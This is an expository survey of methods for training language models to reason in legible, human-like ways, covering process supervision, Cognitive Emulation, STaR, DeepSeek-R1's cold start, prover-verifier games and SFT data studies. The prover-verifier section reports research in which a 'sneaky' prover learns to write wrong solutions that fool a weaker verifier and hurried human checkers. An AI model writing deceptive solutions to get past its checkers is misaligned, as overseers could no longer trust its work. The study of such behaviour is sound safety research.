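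Ought's proposal allowed for human feedback as well as demonstrations, so a model could propose a step that no person had written or thought of, as long as someone could judge it. Ought later developed these ideas in Elicit, an AI research assistant.

A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made a similar case for rewarding each correct step. These rewards train the model to write a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", which OpenAI also expected to be easier to interpret.

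Safer methods often perform worse, a drawback known as an alignment tax, and developers under pressure to release the most capable model may refuse to accept it. OpenAI reported a "negative alignment tax" in mathematics because grading steps gave better results than grading answers. It compared how well two reward models picked correct solutions from a set, so the result did not show that step grades had changed how a model reasons. OpenAI said it did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

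People can also approve a step that they could not have predicted. A mathematician may check a surprising substitution in a minute and approve it, yet have no idea what the model will do next. Grading steps helps people check the reasoning and may discourage reward hacking, but it helps less with predicting the model's failures.

### Keeping a system within human limits

The start-up Conjecture mainly wanted to foresee failures. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed building systems that would play chess well "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to keep the systems' abilities within a range that people understand, so that a harmless system couldn't become dangerous without anyone noticing.

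Conjecture argued that people have long experience of where human thinking works and where it fails, not that people are safe by nature or that human thinking holds up in every situation. Laws and institutions also depend on assumptions about human abilities. A rule that gives the public 30 days to comment on a plan depends on nobody being able to write a million different comments in an afternoon. A system that thinks at a human level and in a human way should fit these arrangements, and Conjecture expected it to fail in human-like ways when something went wrong.

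Its test was whether these systems could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. The systems didn't have to simulate neurons. They could even contain neural networks, as long as each part produced what a human mind logically would and did nothing unaccounted for in the background.

That last condition rules out most of what developers would call training on human reasoning. SFT on human solutions can make a model's text resemble human work, but it doesn't constrain what happens inside the model. Conjecture presented Cognitive Emulation as an alternative to large pretrained models modified by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A base model trained to copy human-annotated traces would still be the kind of system Conjecture wanted to avoid.

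Conjecture published few technical details, because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. It later promoted the idea commercially in *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, promising business users workflows that they could read and edit to correct errors.

By December 2024 Conjecture was offering Tactics, a platform for running small AI programs, and CTAC, a language that combined ordinary code with instructions to a language model. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases. They said they had already done a fair amount of work on it, but described it as a goal they had not yet reached. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had led Conjecture, announced that the company was closing.

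One of Leahy and Alfour's examples, Voyager, shows how hard it is to keep even readable steps organized. Voyager plays Minecraft by having GPT-4 write small programs as skills, which later skills can reuse. People can read every program, but they noted that the collection began with sensible skills for making a chest or mining coal and ended up with clutter such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-author of its 2023 case for grading steps, supported the link between human-like thinking and predictability. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said of AI systems, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes". *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) reported his examples of AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts, and the strongest chess programs,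 which are unpredictable even to the best human players.

Sutskever also explained why reasoning is less predictable than earlier deep learning, in remarks transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*. He said earlier deep learning essentially copied human intuition, the kind of processing a brain does in a tenth of a second. Reasoning can go on for much longer and explore far more options, so its results are less obvious.

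The chess example partly weakens his argument, because a spectator who can't predict the program's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will beat any human. Predicting the result may be enough for a system with a well-chosen goal, but not where the means matter as much as the result, as they do for the company with the defective product.

His remark also concerns how much a system reasons, not who taught it. A model trained only on human traces might become less predictable too if it reasoned for long enough. The game programs he mentioned don't show whether the training or the amount of reasoning makes a system less predictable, because they differ from people both in how they learned and in how many moves they consider. Measurements of how language models behave after different kinds of training are better evidence than the analogy.

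### Copying the text without the thinking

All these hopes depend on the assumption that a model that writes human-like steps also thinks somewhat like a human. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that training on human text gives little reason to expect this. He knew the opposing hope well because he had the final say on which stories earned a prize in the Visible Thoughts Project.

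He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. A person can write an entry by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting the entry from left to right has to factor the product, which is practically impossible if the primes are large enough.

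A model predicting human text also has to work out which errors a person will make, whereas the person just makes them. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who plays a character so well that she reproduces the character's mistakes without being equally prone to them herself. He concluded that because the model's task is different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if the model solved it by thinking as humans do.

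In the party problem, the human solution adds a stray 3. A model that reproduces the 3 may have made the same mistake as the writer, or it may have learned to predict that this kind of writer makes this kind of mistake. Both models would write the same text, but the second might stop making the mistake if the context suggested a more careful writer, so its past human-like errors would be a poor guide to its future failures.

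A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report, which is just as hard to do perfectly as predicting text. Yudkowsky replied that he was arguing against a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

Another reader objected that the post describes the training task, while its title is about what the trained model is. This seems right, because a real model predicts far from perfectly, and the easiest way for it to predict a person's next step may be to do something similar to what the person did. The post's argument shows that training on human text doesn't force a model to think like a human, but models may do so anyway.

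Another commenter defended thinking of a model as an imitator because it helps users predict how the model will perform. Users who think this way will expect it to struggle when asked for an obscure algorithm unlike anything on the internet. "Token predictor" is a more accurate description but doesn't help users make that prediction.

Part of Yudkowsky's case also applies less to annotated traces than to ordinary text. He noted that people often spend hours on a passage that the model must predict word by word, with limited computation for each word. Written thoughts spread that work over more words. Lior's line about the fire, for example, is much easier to predict once the notes have mentioned the mage. Training on such notes makes it easier for the model to use the written steps than to guess the line without them, but doesn't force it to use them. MIRI accepted this limit and said that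 how the model works internally "is left unconstrained".

A model that imitates human writing well can still fail in ways that its human sources don't. In the same discussion, a reader who agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun described asking ChatGPT to analyse chess games. At some point it would write that the queen had been captured when it hadn't, a mistake that chess books don't make. It then continued as if the capture were real, and its moves stopped making sense. Another reader replied that people also misread positions but notice and correct the error, and thought that ChatGPT could do the same. ChatGPT has improved greatly since then, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a model that writes like a person will fail only in the ways people do.

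### What the solver never writes down

DeepSeek-AI and OpenAI's Parascandolo both complained that written solutions omit much of the thinking behind them. Supporters of human-like reasoning agree. Leahy and Alfour noted that mathematicians pass on most of their techniques for finding proofs by word of mouth, and a major aim of their Cognitive Emulation proposal was to turn such intuitions into something software could reuse.

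A natural reply is to record more of the process. MIRI asked authors for the thoughts they had before writing, and allowed notes about where they got stuck and had to back up. CeSIA describes a more exact version called procedural cloning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022. To teach a model to get through a maze, researchers record every intermediate step of a search program as well as the move it chooses. The model learns to reproduce the search before it moves.

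This works for a maze because a program can log everything it does, but people can't. Conjecture called computation that nobody understands "Magic", and conceded that much of human intuition fits that description. A mathematician can report thinking of a certain substitution but often can't say where the idea came from. More detailed annotation would capture more of the steps that people notice, but not the process that suggested them.

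The gap between a solver's reasoning and the written steps hinders prediction more than checking. A reader can verify a substitution without knowing what prompted it. But to predict which substitution the model will try on a new problem, or when it will fail to find one, the reader would need to know what the solver couldn't write down.

### Losing to competitors

Even if training on human reasoning makes models safer, developers may reject it if another method produces stronger models. Ought raised this objection to its own proposal. Developers can take a system made of understandable parts and adjust all the parts together to improve its overall score. The score rises, but soon nobody can say what any one part does. Ought acknowledged that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and called the history of machine learning "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning".

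Ought replied that if early advanced systems cause trouble, the advantages of supervising process will become obvious, and people will probably switch to it for the most important uses. They can do that only if someone has already developed the methods. New laws might also favour systems whose reasoning people can inspect. It would be enough for most systems to be largely process-based, with a little optimisation for outcomes.

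That reply works only if people recognise a warning in time, and it's weakest where the failure is gradual or hidden. OpenAI offered a more attractive answer, since developers would adopt a safer method that also performs better without needing a warning. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero later reached its competition scores without having its steps graded, so developers no longer had to pay for step labels to get strong results in mathematics.

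Conjecture admitted that its approach was slower. It compared Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a great deal of specialised human work, with AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and much stronger. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* warned that even if Cognitive Emulation worked, it could become "just another horse entering the race", because its success would encourage others to copy the new design without the same safety properties or caution.

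By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour were no longer relying on the method to win that race. In their roadmap, they assumed that society would choose not to build superintelligence directly, as it has chosen not to build other catastrophic technologies, and they cited a separate policy plan for achieving that.

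## The case for combining them, and what it costs

A developer can train the same model with both methods, using human-written traces to set the form of the reasoning and outcome rewards to raise its quality. This could work because an outcome reward doesn't depend on wording. If a model already writes clear steps in English, and clear steps lead to right answers as often as any others do, rewarding right answers doesn't push the model towards a different style.

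If a less readable style of reasoning solves more problems, outcome-reward training will push the model towards it. The developer then has to give up some accuracy to keep the reasoning readable. Researchers have measured this loss in several ways, and their estimates range from almost none to most of the accuracy gained in training.

### A few examples and a filter

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of the mixture. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about ten questions with the reasoning written out. They put these examples before each question in a large set that had answers but no reasoning, so that GPT-J would write a trace and an answer in the same manner. They discarded the traces that ended in a wrong answer, ran SFT on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model writing the traces. Each round of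 SFT started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the examples alone and 72.5% after this training. When trained on the answers without any reasoning, it scored 60.0%, while GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when trained the same way.

The gain was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-J scored 5.8% when trained on answers alone and 10.7% when trained on its own reasoning traces. Cobbe and colleagues' model of the same size had reached 20.6% with human-written solutions. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but one likely reason for the gap is that GPT-J could learn only from the 28.7% of training problems it managed to answer, while the human-written solutions covered all of them.

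The handful of examples also affected the form of the traces long after the first round. When Zelikman and colleagues left the examples out of later prompts, the model's traces drifted from the original style. They drifted much less when the examples stayed in. The researchers suggested keeping the examples where a consistent style matters, for instance to help people follow the explanations, but noted that dropping them might free the model from their limits.

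Filtering by the final answer improved the quality of the reasoning much less. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, so a guess is right about 20% of the time, and a trace with bad reasoning can pass the filter. Some traces that passed only asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that one option had it, then concluded that this option was correct. The researchers tried making the sampling more random to collect more correct attempts, but this let through more right answers with wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written working became nonsense.

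### Rewriting a model's own reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a *cold start*, a short round of SFT on reasoning traces before outcome-reward training.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek-AI made the cold-start traces from R1-Zero's outputs. The company collected thousands of problems, ran R1-Zero on each one several times, and kept the outputs that had correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these traces in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them, using the human rewrites as examples, and people checked everything it produced.

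The preferred trace starts by working out what the problem requires, then reasons in detail, reflects and checks. It uses the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". So people chose the style of reasoning after R1-Zero had learned how to reach the answer.

DeepSeek-AI said it used the cold start mainly to improve the product, because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person's own thoughts. It didn't present the cold start as a safety measure, and it warned that this style "may elicit unwarranted trust from users" and that the vivid patterns mostly reflect choices by its engineers rather than human-like intelligence. It also acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw traces might have potential beyond what people currently know about reasoning, which rewriting could lose.

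Human-like traces may not make a model safer. They may be easier to follow, but their friendly tone could lead readers to check them less carefully.

The full pipeline had four stages, and DeepSeek-AI named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. SFT on the cold-start traces turned the base model into Dev1.
2. Outcome-reward training turned Dev1 into Dev2, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
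3. DeepSeek-AI sampled new traces from the reward-trained model and kept the correct ones. It discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which it added about 200,000 others, on tasks such as writing and translation. SFT on all of these, starting from the base model again, produced Dev3.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for reasoning, helpfulness and safety, produced R1. The helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

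### What the cold start did to the scores

DeepSeek-AI tested the model at every stage. In the table, CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reply. All scores are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
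|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

After the cold start, Dev1 scored 25 points higher than R1-Zero on IF-Eval, but 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the loss in reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

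But R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of outcome-reward training, while Dev1 had none. It is fairer to compare Dev1 with the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began. A few thousand traces raised that score by 43 points. Even in the table's comparison with R1-Zero, Dev1 did better on LiveCodeBench.

The result is even harder to interpret because the traces came from R1-Zero, so Dev1 was trained on reasoning that outcome rewards had already improved. Solutions that people worked out from scratch might have made a better or worse cold start, but we can't tell which from this pipeline.

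The final R1 model scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but was still 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA Diamond. By then it had learned from about 800,000 further examples and two rounds of reinforcement learning, so a shortage of cold-start data no longer seems a good explanation. The gap might instead come from the limit on output length, since R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt late in its training, while R1's first round stopped at 32,768. The requirement that R1 keep to one language might also have contributed. Isolating the effect of the cold start would require two otherwise identical runs, with and without the rewritten traces.

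Dev3 shows how much a model can gain from imitation when the traces are good. DeepSeek-AI trained it with SFT alone, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. Most of the reasoning traces it learned from came from a model trained with rewards, so Dev3 was largely imitating solutions found through reward training.

The scores give some idea of how much the human-like style reduced performance, but none of the tests measured how much easier the reasoning became to read. IF-Eval comes closest, though it tests the reply the user asked for rather than the reasoning.

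### Keeping to one language

DeepSeek-AI thinks R1-Zero mixed languages because the base model's training data was mostly in Chinese and English. Outcome rewards didn't discourage the mixing as long as the answer was right.

For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

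A right answer gets 1 for accuracy, and the language reward can add at most 1, so a wrong answer in perfect English can't outscore a right answer in mixed languages. The language reward can still have a strong effect, because GRPO rescales the differences within each group of attempts. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are right, with 8 entirely in English and 8 containing 2% Chinese words. The mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Accuracy alone gives advantages of the same size in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers. On problems that the model always or never solves, every attempt gets the same accuracy reward, so only the language reward can affect the advantages.

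*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language of the model's traces consistent, whereas without it they mixed languages more and more as training went on. Accuracy was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding with the reward. DeepSeek-AI accepted that loss because people prefer the more readable output. The test used a much smaller model than R1, so the effect on R1's accuracy may have been different.

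Later studies suggest that the effect of restricting a model to one language depends heavily on the task and the language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview by restricting it to Chinese on questions asked in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but rose on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam. The researchers attribute the rise to the model being better at those particular problems in Chinese than in English, so that switching languages hurt it.

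A reward for language consistency reduced accuracy more in *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025). With the reward, a model trained on German problems kept to one language up to 99.9% of the time, but its accuracy dropped sharply, to 52.0%. On one German question, the model trained without the reward mixed English and German and reached the right answer, while the one trained with it reasoned only in German and made faulty steps. Accuracy probably fell because models reason best in the languages they have seen most. If so, a model restricted to English might lose little accuracy.

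*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models answer in the requested language less reliably as problems get harder, while other models stay fairly stable. Letting a model reason in whatever language it preferred didn't solve this. On the hardest problems, a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered in the requested language less than 90% of the time in six of the eight languages tested.

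The best evidence that traces can set the form of reasoning, and that this form can then survive outcome rewards, comes from a study of Greek. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) started with models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek (0 of 1,000 traces tested). After SFT on Greek examples, about half of which contained reasoning, about 98% of the traces were in Greek. Accuracy changed no more than it did when the same training was repeated with a different random seed, which moved the score by up to 7.7 points.

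The researchers then trained the Alibaba model with outcome rewards for correct, complete and properly formatted answers, but not for using Greek. The share of replies without the requested answer line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and answers stopped appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning stayed in Greek on 98.2% of questions. A control run with random rewards changed almost nothing, so the format improved because of what the training rewarded.

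This supports half of the case for combining the methods. The form lasted through the reward training, but accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, less than the variation between seeds, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't claim a gain in reasoning quality. The reward training was also brief, with 16,000 attempts compared with about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the form could still fade in a longer run.

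The Greek training also made the models harder to direct. An earlier version of the Alibaba model, trained to write only in Greek, followed none of 1,000 instructions to reason in English. The released version, trained to reason in the language of the question, followed 44.8% of them. Extra rewards for following the instructions raised this to 53.9%. A reader who doesn't know Greek would care about being able to switch the reasoning to English as much as about how readable the Greek is.

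### The legibility tax

A trace in a single language can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could check a model's solutions before and after outcome-reward training. They called the accuracy a model loses when training also keeps its solutions easy to check the "legibility tax".

Researchers started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had received a little supervised fine-tuning on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. They rewarded it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

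OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes a test in which contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but as training went on they became slower and made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was steepest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

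Length could explain some of this, since a person with 45 seconds will struggle with any long solution. With more time, the contractors might have done better on the longer solutions, though probably not on those that had become unintelligible.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much weaker one. The weak model, or *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The strong model, or *prover*, played one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that the verifier would also accept. The reward that worked best was:

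$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer does not fit the role}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. A solution less convincing than average gets −1 whether or not it is correct, so the prover has to learn to convince the verifier first. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included the latest sneaky solutions, and the prover had to find other ways to fool it.

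In one of their problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The problem asks for the father's age, which is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplies 3 by 5 to get 15 for Shawna's age, then gets 75 for her father's. Its multiplication is correct, but it makes a mistake in turning the words into numbers, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

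By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover had gained about half as much accuracy as it would have from rewarding answers alone. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to high accuracy but solutions that were hard to check.

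The starting model, the closest thing in the experiment to a model that learned only from human reasoning, was legible but inaccurate. Rewarding only correct answers made it accurate but illegible, and the game produced a model between these two in both accuracy and legibility. Combining human-like form with outcome rewards therefore gave up some of the accuracy that outcome rewards alone achieved, though the researchers measured this on one set of school-level problems. The method also produced a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, people found these solutions harder to spot in later rounds.

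Two years later, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found a larger tax and a possible way round it. Working with a 7-billion-parameter model, they compared three kinds of training on school mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 9.6% |
| Rewards for right answers only | 57.0% |
| A prover-verifier game similar to Kirchner and colleagues' | 22.3% |
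| Rewards for right answers, then a separate "translator" | 56.9% |

The translator is a second model that rewrites the first model's solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The first model only has to be correct, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time on a separate test set.

This almost removes the tax, but the readable solution may follow a different route from the one that produced the answer. Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when its answer matches the solver's, which is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense. A sound proof is enough for someone checking whether the answer is 45, but it may not help at all if they want to know how the model reasons. DeepSeek-AI faced the same difficulty when it had a model turn R1-Zero's traces into short solutions, and it told that model not to add any steps of its own.

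Kim and Lee also didn't test their solutions on people, though they observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured. They suggested that the older method might do better if the prover could think before writing its proof, so their 22.3% may overstate the tax.

The figures from different studies can't be compared directly. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some test whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, while others test whether a person, or an AI judge standing in for one, can follow the text. A trace can pass the second test and fail the first if each sentence makes sense but the trace omits a crucial step that only a stronger model could fill in.

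### Hints for problems the model never solves

Traces can also help with problems the model fails on every attempt, where outcome rewards give no signal. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) studied the effect of problem difficulty using small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Outcome rewards extended a model's ability when the training problems were slightly harder than those it had learned before. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but solves at least once in many.

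They also found that more next-token training on problems near that boundary, followed by outcome rewards, beat rewards alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems with the same computing budget. This result supports combining the two learning rules, but because a program wrote the solutions, it doesn't show that people have to supply the examples.

A hint can bring a harder problem within reach. When the model failed a question, STaR told it the correct answer and asked for a trace that led there. Zelikman and colleagues then removed the hint and ran SFT on the trace, as if the model had found the answer unaided. This worked well for addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. On GSM8K, GPT-J seldom produced a usable solution even when given the answer, so the hints added solutions to only 0.5% of the training problems and raised accuracy from 10.1% to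 10.7%.

Another drawback of answer hints is that they train a model to argue for a conclusion it already has, which CeSIA's conditions for trusting visible reasoning rule out. When a question has five options, a model can make almost any of them sound plausible.

The hybrid methods that Jiang and colleagues describe avoid this because they supply only an expert's opening steps, and the model still has to find the answer. Suppose a problem takes six steps, and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem in 0.4% of attempts, so a group of 16 attempts has only a 6% chance of including a success. That chance rises to 65% if the expert supplies the first three steps, and to 94% if the expert supplies four.

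The developer then has to decide which steps to train on. If the developer updates the model only on its own steps, the expert's trace serves just as a starting point, and people have little influence on the style of what follows. Training on the expert's steps as well means the model again learns to imitate human reasoning, including its style.

Either way, the model must eventually work without the hint, because nobody will supply one when the model is in use. A developer can shorten the hint as the model improves, until the model starts from the bare problem. That should work if the steps are about equally hard, but it's less promising if the difficulty lies in one idea near the beginning, such as the surprising substitution that opens a proof. The model might become very good at finishing such proofs and still never think of the substitution. STaR's results can't settle this, since its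 hints were answers rather than steps.

### Who still writes the traces

STaR needed about ten written examples, and DeepSeek-AI had people edit and check traces a model had produced. Both avoided most of the cost of having people write full solutions.

Besides cost, another reason to let a model write the explanations is that people may prefer them. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 online workers to rank explanations of answers to CommonsenseQA questions. The workers were 74% more likely to prefer GPT-J's explanations to those that people had written for an earlier dataset. The researchers thought this showed how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and didn't conclude that GPT-J reasoned as well as a person.

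Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar experience with human-written explanations in a Greek dataset. They scored each trace from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to signs that the writer had tried something, noticed a flaw and gone back. The human explanations averaged 0.27, and a model's new traces for the same questions averaged 0.68. The gap isn't surprising, because people leave out this kind of backtracking when they write up an answer. The higher-scoring traces did not measurably improve accuracy.

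Their own training set, published in August 2026, shows that a small developer can now get most of its reasoning examples without human-written traces. Of its 59,107 reasoning examples, 98.5% were synthetic. Commercial models wrote new Greek solutions to existing questions, and the researchers kept those whose answers matched the known ones. Such data also appears to be cheap. DeepSeek-AI estimated the computing cost of creating its SFT data at $10,000, out of $294,000 for training R1-Zero and R1, not counting what it paid annotators.

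In 2025 DeepSeek-AI still relied on human annotation for tasks without a reliable checker, but it's hard to tell how much human reasoning the largest laboratories pay for in 2026. Papers that describe synthetic data are weak evidence, because a laboratory that pays experts for their reasoning has little incentive to publish what it buys.

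## Whether imitating human solutions limits ability

DeepSeek-AI claims that human examples limit a model's ability. This could be true because people write solutions that models learn little from, or because copying teaches less than trial and error, whoever wrote the text. Researchers can test the first explanation by using SFT on solutions from a different author, and the second by keeping the same problems and changing the learning rule.

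### Human and model-written solutions to the same kinds of problems

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of SFT data for small open models: solutions written by people, a stronger model's traces with right answers, and the stronger model's traces with wrong answers. Developers normally discard traces with wrong answers, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR. The stronger model was usually Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. It made 64 attempts at each problem, and when these included both successes and failures, the researchers picked one of each at random.

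They tested the trained models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH collection. MATH also has 7,500 training problems with human solutions. The table shows the best accuracy each model reached during training. For accuracy before training, it shows the better result from two prompts, one without examples and one with four.

| Model | Test | Before training | Human solutions | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
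|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 25% | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 69% | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH500 | 17% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 53% |

For Gemma and Llama, training on human solutions gave the lowest scores on both tests, below even training on traces with wrong answers. It beat prompting with four examples only for Gemma on GSM8K, by 4 points.

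Qwen2.5-1.5B, from Alibaba, is an exception. Trained on human solutions, it did as well on MATH500 as when trained on any of the model-written sets, including some from larger Qwen models. Chandra and colleagues suggest that it had little left to learn from such problems because it already solved more than half of them.

The 2-point lead of wrong-answer traces over right-answer traces on GSM8K means little with 1,319 test problems. Those runs also used only 594 training examples of each kind, because Gemma-2-27B-IT gave so few wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B's results on MATH500 are more reliable. Over five runs with different random seeds, it averaged 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong-answer traces and 22.3% with right-answer traces, with less than a point of variation between runs. Human solutions also came last under all six combinations of batch size and learning rate that the researchers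 tried.

SFT on wrong-answer traces can help because most of the steps it teaches may be right. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, and one bag tears and loses half its sugar. A wrong-answer trace gets the first three steps right, finding 6 kilos per bag, 3 kilos lost and 3 left in the torn bag. Only the last step is wrong. It counts the three untouched bags at 3 kilos each, which gives a total of 12 kilos left instead of 21.

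The researchers read ten reasoning traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT that ended in wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten that ended in right answers and found faulty reasoning in four. One of those four counted the same three sets of courses three times and reached the correct total of 9 by luck.

Even when the same model writes all the traces, it still matters whether they reach the right answer. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong answers. Countdown comes with no human solutions, so this experiment can't show how training on them would compare.

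### Distance from the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues think human solutions did badly because they were too different from what the model would write itself. They measured this difference by the SFT loss at the start of training. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on right-answer traces and 0.58 on wrong-answer traces. A loss of 0.86 per token means the model typically gave the next token a probability of about 42%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 57%.

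A model has to change more to reproduce text to which it assigns a low probability, and much of that change may go toward matching the text's wording, such as the name "Beth" in the cookie problem. *On the Generalization of SFT* predicted a similar pattern from the weight SFT implicitly puts on unlikely text. The new results fit that explanation but don't rule out others.

To test the idea, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions to MATH problems while keeping their logical steps. This raised accuracy on MATH500 from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B reached 34% with Gemma-2-27B-IT's own traces that ended in right answers, so the human ideas were at least as useful as the stronger model's once a model had reworded them.

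But the measured distance hardly changed. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell by about 3%, from 3.996 to 3.873. That shift seems too small to explain the 7-point rise in accuracy by itself.

The rewording may also have made the steps clearer. One human solution gives the area of a circle of radius 1 as π(1²) = π, while the reworded version first mentions the formula πr². In that example, only the reworded version ends with the phrase that the prompt requests for a final answer, so some of the gain might come from learning the expected format.

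Results in programming raise the same doubt. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with human-written solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 28% of the test tasks after SFT on those solutions and 46% after SFT on reworded versions. The researchers told the rewording model to preserve the exact logic, so most of the 18-point gain presumably came from coding style or layout.

Familiar wording alone isn't enough. The researchers also told Gemma-2-27B-IT to write solutions in which every step was wrong. Asked how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 make 32 gallons, it multiplied by the square root of 24, later divided by the cube root of 4, and got 9.26 instead of 3. These solutions were about as predictable to Gemma-2-2B as the correct traces, with a starting loss of 0.59.

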